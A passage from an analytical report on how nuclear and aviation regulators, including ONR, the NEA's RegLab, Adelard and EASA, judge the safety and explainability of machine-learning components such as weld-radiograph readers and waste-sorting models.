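The participants did not think anyone could yet quantify the reliability of an AI component. Where a failure could have significant consequences, they advised assuming a failure probability of 1. Suppose a plant uses a system once a year, and the system must not cause harm more than once in 10,000 years. If the company could claim that the AI fails once in 100 uses, an independent barrier behind it could also fail once in 100. If the company has to assume that the AI always fails, the barrier may fail only once in 10,000 uses. The AI then contributes nothing to the safety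 argument, and explaining it would not change the calculation. The company would have to justify using it by other benefits, such as lower radiation doses for workers.

Participants in the glovebox discussion arrived at a physical version of the same idea. The key change they identified to justify letting the robot work autonomously was a containment strong enough to withstand any force the arm could exert in a fault. A reviewer can check the containment's strength with ordinary structural calculations.

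ONR and the Environment Agency report little discussion of explanation methods. They suggest it may be prudent to treat AI components as black boxes and judge the whole system by its outputs, provided that people know its failure modes and can recognise them. They wanted users to begin with "a spirit of distrust", but foresaw that an operator might one day have to justify overruling the AI. The participants did not settle what the operator could base that justification on. One suggestion was that a member of the engineering panel should represent the AI system in discussions.

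A separate workshop considered whether machine learning could help predict how important structures degrade, which is closer to the kind of calculation that supports a licence. The answer depended on how much safety relied on the structure. For structures that matter little to safety, companies could use machine learning to inform automated processes and prove concepts. For more important ones, it could help optimise safety margins if the company treated the uncertainty conservatively. For the most important, ONR thought it would be difficult to make machine learning a primary argument in a safety case, although it might help show how conservative the existing margins are.

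### Weld images and nuclear waste, 2026

The next British exercise used more detailed proposals. From September 2025 to March 2026, ONR worked with other regulators and four nuclear companies on models that interpret images. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes the workshops, which again used a mock case. The case addressed whether the requirements were adequate and whether the system would meet them, both now and in the future.

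Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building Hinkley Point C proposed a model to read radiographs of welds. One component would find the films with defects, and another would decide which defects needed action. A radiographer would review every film with an actionable defect but only a sample of the rest. The target was the current industry standard, a 90 percent chance of detecting an actionable defect, shown at 95 percent confidence. Under the same reasoning as the 59-run rule, a model could meet this target by finding all of 29 independent test defects, or 45 out of 46.

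Even 29 realistic examples of each defect may be hard to collect, because good manufacturing makes defects rare. ONR suggests considering data from other applications or synthetic images. The developers had also trained and tested their models only on images of defects. Such a test can measure how often the model finds a defect, but it provides little information about false alarms on sound welds.

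The sampling plan, in which a radiographer rereads a random 5 percent of the radiographs the model clears, is better at revealing a decline in detection than at catching individual mistakes. If 100 of 10,000 radiographs show an actionable defect and the model detects 90 percent of them, it clears ten defective welds. A human reader working to the same standard would miss about as many, so these misses do not make the model worse than current practice. The radiographer's sample has a 60 percent chance of including none of the ten. If detection fell to 70 percent, the model would clear 30 defective welds, and the sample would include at least one of them 79 percent of the time.

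ONR notes that a person can validate a narrow model like this more easily than a general-purpose one, since a radiographer can check the film for the defect. A highlighted defect, like a highlighted path through a maze, is therefore a useful explanation because a person can verify it. When the model clears a film, it gives the radiographer nothing similar to check, and the dangerous errors are films it clears despite a defect.

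The two waste proposals came from Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services. In one, a model would use video of falling sludge to estimate how runny it was and advise an operator how far to fill a storage container. The preliminary target was to characterise at least two of every three drops correctly. If each estimate were right 80 percent of the time and errors were independent, the model would meet the target in about 90 percent of sets of three. But errors might not be independent, since a dirty lens could spoil all three estimates. The participants were assessing a plan, because the developers had not yet created the training data.

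The other model would pick out particular items of waste, which people now do by eye. It detected about 80 percent of them, while the existing process sends no items to the wrong place. A gamma detector that uses no AI would then check the radioactivity of the items the model had identified. This second barrier is independent of the model and can correct a false identification. But as ONR describes the arrangement, the detector examines only the items the model picks out, so any item the model misses would need some other check.

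ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation, but said that whether they could meet safety requirements would depend on the detailed design. This is much weaker than an approval. The project's first stated aim was to accelerate the use of AI in nuclear installations. A government scheme with similar goals funded it, and the participating companies wanted to use the technology. This doesn't make the technical findings wrong, but a group assembled to accelerate the use of AI is not well placed to conclude that a proposal should be abandoned.

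ONR says that clear explanations and visible uncertainty support the right level of trust, and warns against both too much trust and too little. In the experiments with people described earlier, however, explanations often made people accept wrong answers as readily as right ones.

### RegLab and the demand to show the working

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) ran a sandbox called RegLab between August and October 2025. Regulators or technical bodies from Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Britain and the United States supported it. Participants wrote a mock case for a model that monitors live plant data for anomalies, and examined the case in two workshops.

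NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* states that explainable AI was considered essential for supporting a safety justification, but insufficient by itself where the safety implications are high. Defence in depth remained the foundation for high-consequence uses. AI systems should also be able to "show their working" with quantifiable, auditable justifications.

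The word "essential" sets a stricter standard than the US decision of 2000 on sensor monitoring, which concerned a similar task and required no account of how the algorithm reached a prediction. The difference may come from how people would use the output. In 2000 it determined when technicians calibrated a sensor, and they calibrated part of each group whatever the output was. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that RegLab's participants also considered using AI to justify running a plant closer to its operating limits. They insisted on diverse and redundant barriers for that use.

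One such barrier was hybrid modelling, in which fixed rules or a physics model corroborate the AI's output. Another was keeping the AI as a secondary analysis to supplement conventional methods. The benefit depends on how often the two methods fail together. If the AI and the physics model each miss one dangerous condition in 100, and their failures are independent, both miss one in 10,000. If the physics model instead misses a tenth of the conditions that the AI misses, perhaps because both use the same faulty sensor, both miss one in 1,000. A reviewer can check for shared sensors and data without knowing how the AI works internally.

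The participants emphasized data as much as explanation. They wanted independent verification of the training data, records of its sources, and tight limits to keep the model within the conditions it was trained on. They also thought the industry's long experience of assessing human decisions could help it set expectations for AI. This is a reasonable starting point, although most models, unlike trained operators, cannot answer follow-up questions.

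The demand to "show their working" is still vague. An auditor can recompute the numbers in a SHAP chart, but an input can have a positive contribution even when the prediction falls as that input rises. NEA lists standards for verifying and validating AI among the priorities for further work. According to NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*, the next RegLab cycle was to take up a new topic, with its own workshop in South Korea in May 2026.

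### Adelard's case against relying on the AI component

The most detailed British argument comes from two reports, published in 2026, that Adelard wrote for ONR. Adelard also drafted the 2023 mock case and helped run that sandbox, so its agreement with the sandbox's findings does not independently confirm them.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) first describes how engineers establish confidence in conventional software. They write down what a program should do for every input, trace each requirement to a part of the design, and look for faults at each stage. A trained model's behaviour depends largely on its data, so nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights. Retraining to correct one error may introduce others elsewhere. Because the output can change abruptly between two tested inputs, passing both tests is weak evidence about the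 cases in between. Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently match the reliability of conventional software except in the simplest applications.

ONR reports that research has not yet found suitable ways to assure safety and security where a failure of AI would have significant consequences. It says companies can still use AI successfully in a wide range of nuclear applications if they combine it with other technology. It now also sees signs that a suitable design of the whole system may allow a company to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications.

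Adelard reasons that if anyone could specify the right output for every input, a conventional program could do the job without AI. This reasoning holds for recognising a person in a photograph, but not for a surrogate, which exists only because the original simulation is slow and whose right answer is whatever that simulation would give. It also does not hold for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that replaced a table of correct advice. In such cases a reviewer can check the model against a specification. Critical heat flux is an intermediate case, because only an experiment can supply the right answer.

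Adelard is equally doubtful about explanations, which it accepts only if they are correct and the operator can understand them. It finds that current explainable AI does not meet this standard. It also doubts that a complex model will ever produce a meaningful explanation of its own behaviour, because the model fits data and does not represent the plant in terms an engineer would use. Adelard makes an exception for models such as decision trees, which people can follow more easily. It also warns against reading a model's confidence score as a probability or using it in a reliability calculation.

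The judgement on explanations is too sweeping for some of the methods covered earlier. A response curve correctly shows what a model does when one input changes, and a list of influential measurements can help a reviewer identify a faulty laboratory. Both give the reviewer something to check without requiring the model to represent the plant as an engineer would. The warning about confidence is sound as a default, but developers can test a Gaussian process's ranges against held-back measurements and correct them. Adelard's objections apply most strongly to an operator who receives an explanation with each output and has little time to question it.

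If a company cannot justify using an AI component on evidence about the component alone, it has to justify the system around it. Adelard describes three ways of doing so. The company can show that any output the AI could produce would be harmless, for example because a valve physically cannot open beyond a safe point. It can show that something else would detect a dangerous output and act in time. Or it can argue that the AI removes more risk than it adds. These arguments can be combined, but each has a drawback. Tight limits on the output may remove most of the benefit of using AI, and a monitor needs a reliable way to recognise dangerous outputs. Adelard advises against relying heavily on programs that detect unfamiliar inputs, partly because they depend on the same training data as the model.

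Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) turns this into a scheme for deciding how much assurance a system needs:

| | No effect on safety functions | Minor effect | Significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others can detect the AI's failures | Low | Low | Medium |
| Others cannot detect them | Low | Medium | High |

The risk grades in the table depend on whether somebody would notice a failure, and only indirectly on whether anyone can explain the model. An overprediction of critical heat flux could be both severe and hidden, so it would fall in the last cell.

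Explanation matters more in the later stages of the route map. If conventional software cannot monitor a complex model, a simpler, more readable model might. Adelard suggests, for example, that a decision tree could cross-check a deep neural network's decisions and veto them. The tree would only need to recognise unsafe decisions, which may be easier than matching the network's accuracy. For safety-critical uses, Adelard expects that companies may have to choose models people can understand over models that perform better. This is close to Rudin's position, but Adelard's reason is that assurance methods are immature, not that readable models are just as accurate.

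The route map also recommends research to define explainability for nuclear operations. If the regulator's consultants think the term still needs a definition, applicants would not know what they had to show under a rule that only required a model to be explainable.

### What the formal documents require

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published joint principles in September 2024. As ONR summarises them, they cover the use of existing engineering principles, human and organisational factors, system architecture, lifetime management of the system, and documentation of the assurance case, with no separate heading for explanation. In a passage on trust that Adelard reproduces, the regulators warn that people may either second-guess an AI system or stop checking it. They suggest safeguards such as conventional software, better training, indications of uncertainty, and alarms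 for questionable performance. These safeguards help an operator decide when to doubt an output without requiring an account of how the model produced it.

The NRC has also looked for places where its existing guidance does not fit AI. The Southwest Research Institute assessed this for the agency in 2024 and identified, among other gaps, guidance that implies a person will carry out an action. NRC staff presented further work on gaps in September 2025. A gap analysis identifies what may need changing but does not tell an applicant what evidence to submit. NEA's *Advancing regulatory readiness through AIxpertise project* records that contributors to an NEA event from the NRC and from Canadian and German organisations stressed explainability together with validation and the measurement of uncertainty.

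Aviation guidance is more specific about who needs an explanation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in the 2024 second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, distinguishes explanations used during development and after operation from those used during operation. Developers, approving authorities and accident investigators need to understand how the system behaves and to reconstruct what happened, which also requires recorded data. Pilots and air traffic controllers need task-relevant information in time to use it, and a detailed attribution that might help an investigator could distract a pilot.

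EASA also anticipates that developers may be unable to explain a black-box model sufficiently, so its concept paper includes measures to reduce the remaining risk, such as having another part of the system supervise the AI. These measures can make up for some missing explanation, but the applicant still has to address the explainability objectives. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI as a first step towards formal rules. It planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

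The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is a plan for developing methods and creates no duty to explain a model. It distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn in service, and favours starting with lower-risk uses. Participants in the British sandboxes made the same distinction, and in 2023 they thought that continuously learning systems were unlikely to be justifiable for safety uses.

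The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which is binding law, requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its limitations and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Providers must also prepare technical documentation for the authorities. The Act does not prescribe SHAP, an interpretable model or any other technique. Extra tests can support the required information but cannot replace it.

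High-risk systems under the EU AI Act include certain safety components of regulated products and of critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply. The Act's transparency duties do not apply directly to civil aircraft, but the European Commission must take them into account when it makes aviation rules. The duties were originally to start in August 2026 for infrastructure and August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, so the date that binds a company depends on the amended text.

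| Document | Is explanation required? | For whom? | May other evidence replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-regulator principles, 2024 | Not as a separate principle | Operators should be able to see uncertainty and doubtful performance | Largely, through system design and conventional safeguards |
| NRC gap analyses, 2024 and 2025 | They set no requirement | Not settled | Not settled |
| EASA concept paper, 2024 | Yes, as objectives in guidance | Developers, authorities and investigators; separately, operational users | Partly, through measures that reduce the remaining risk |
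| FAA roadmap, 2024 | It creates no duty | Not specified as a duty | Not settled |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Yes, as transparency, with no fixed method | Organisations using the system, with documentation for authorities | No, but the provider chooses how to comply |

Most of this guidance concerns AI that operates inside a plant or an aircraft, and it fits a licensing calculation less well. Adelard sorts systems by autonomy, from those that only inform people to those that act alone, and counts AI used in design as giving advice. Its route map generally rates advice as low risk, with a possible exception for misleading advice on a critical operation. A network that helps set a reactor's operating limits controls no equipment, but an error in it could affect every hour of operation. It is also not obvious that a calculation done in an office before a plant starts up is a "safety component" under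 the EU Act. A reviewer of such a model would have to rely mainly on the older expectations for calculation methods, such as validation, a justified range of use and a stated uncertainty.

### Goals or rules

ONR concludes from its sandbox that goal-setting regulation accommodates AI better than a rules-based system, whose laws and standards need time to mature. The 2023 exercise supports part of this. Its workshops chose four topics for close study in each application, and the topics for the glovebox were very different from those for structural inspection, so a single list of required tests would have suited one application badly. A rule requiring a particular explanation method would also have become outdated, since researchers have found serious faults in several popular methods.

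However, ONR was judging its own framework, and no rules-based regulator worked through the same proposals for comparison. Goal-setting law also depends on established good practice, which British regulators often use to decide whether a company has done enough. ONR says that good practice for AI in the nuclear sector is still emerging. Without it, applicants do not know what will satisfy a reviewer, and two reviewers could reasonably want different things. Adelard makes a related complaint that the many published principles for trustworthy AI give little guidance on how to apply them or what evidence would show that a system complies.

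With more prescriptive guidance, companies know what the regulator expects before they spend money. Applications are easier to compare, and assessment depends less on each reviewer's knowledge of machine learning, a skill ONR describes as in short supply across the nuclear sector. Prescriptive guidance can also stop applicants from persuading reviewers to waive an inconvenient test. However, a company may meet the listed requirements and stop looking for faults they don't cover.

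The two approaches can be combined. A regulator could ask the same questions of every application, such as how the developer chose the test data, where the model may be used and what would catch a wrong prediction, and let the company choose its methods. EASA's objectives already work somewhat like this. On explainability, the regulator could ask which decision the explanation is meant to support and how the company tested that it does. A company whose case did not depend on explaining the model could say it offers no explanation, and the reviewer would assess the barriers and measurements it offers instead.
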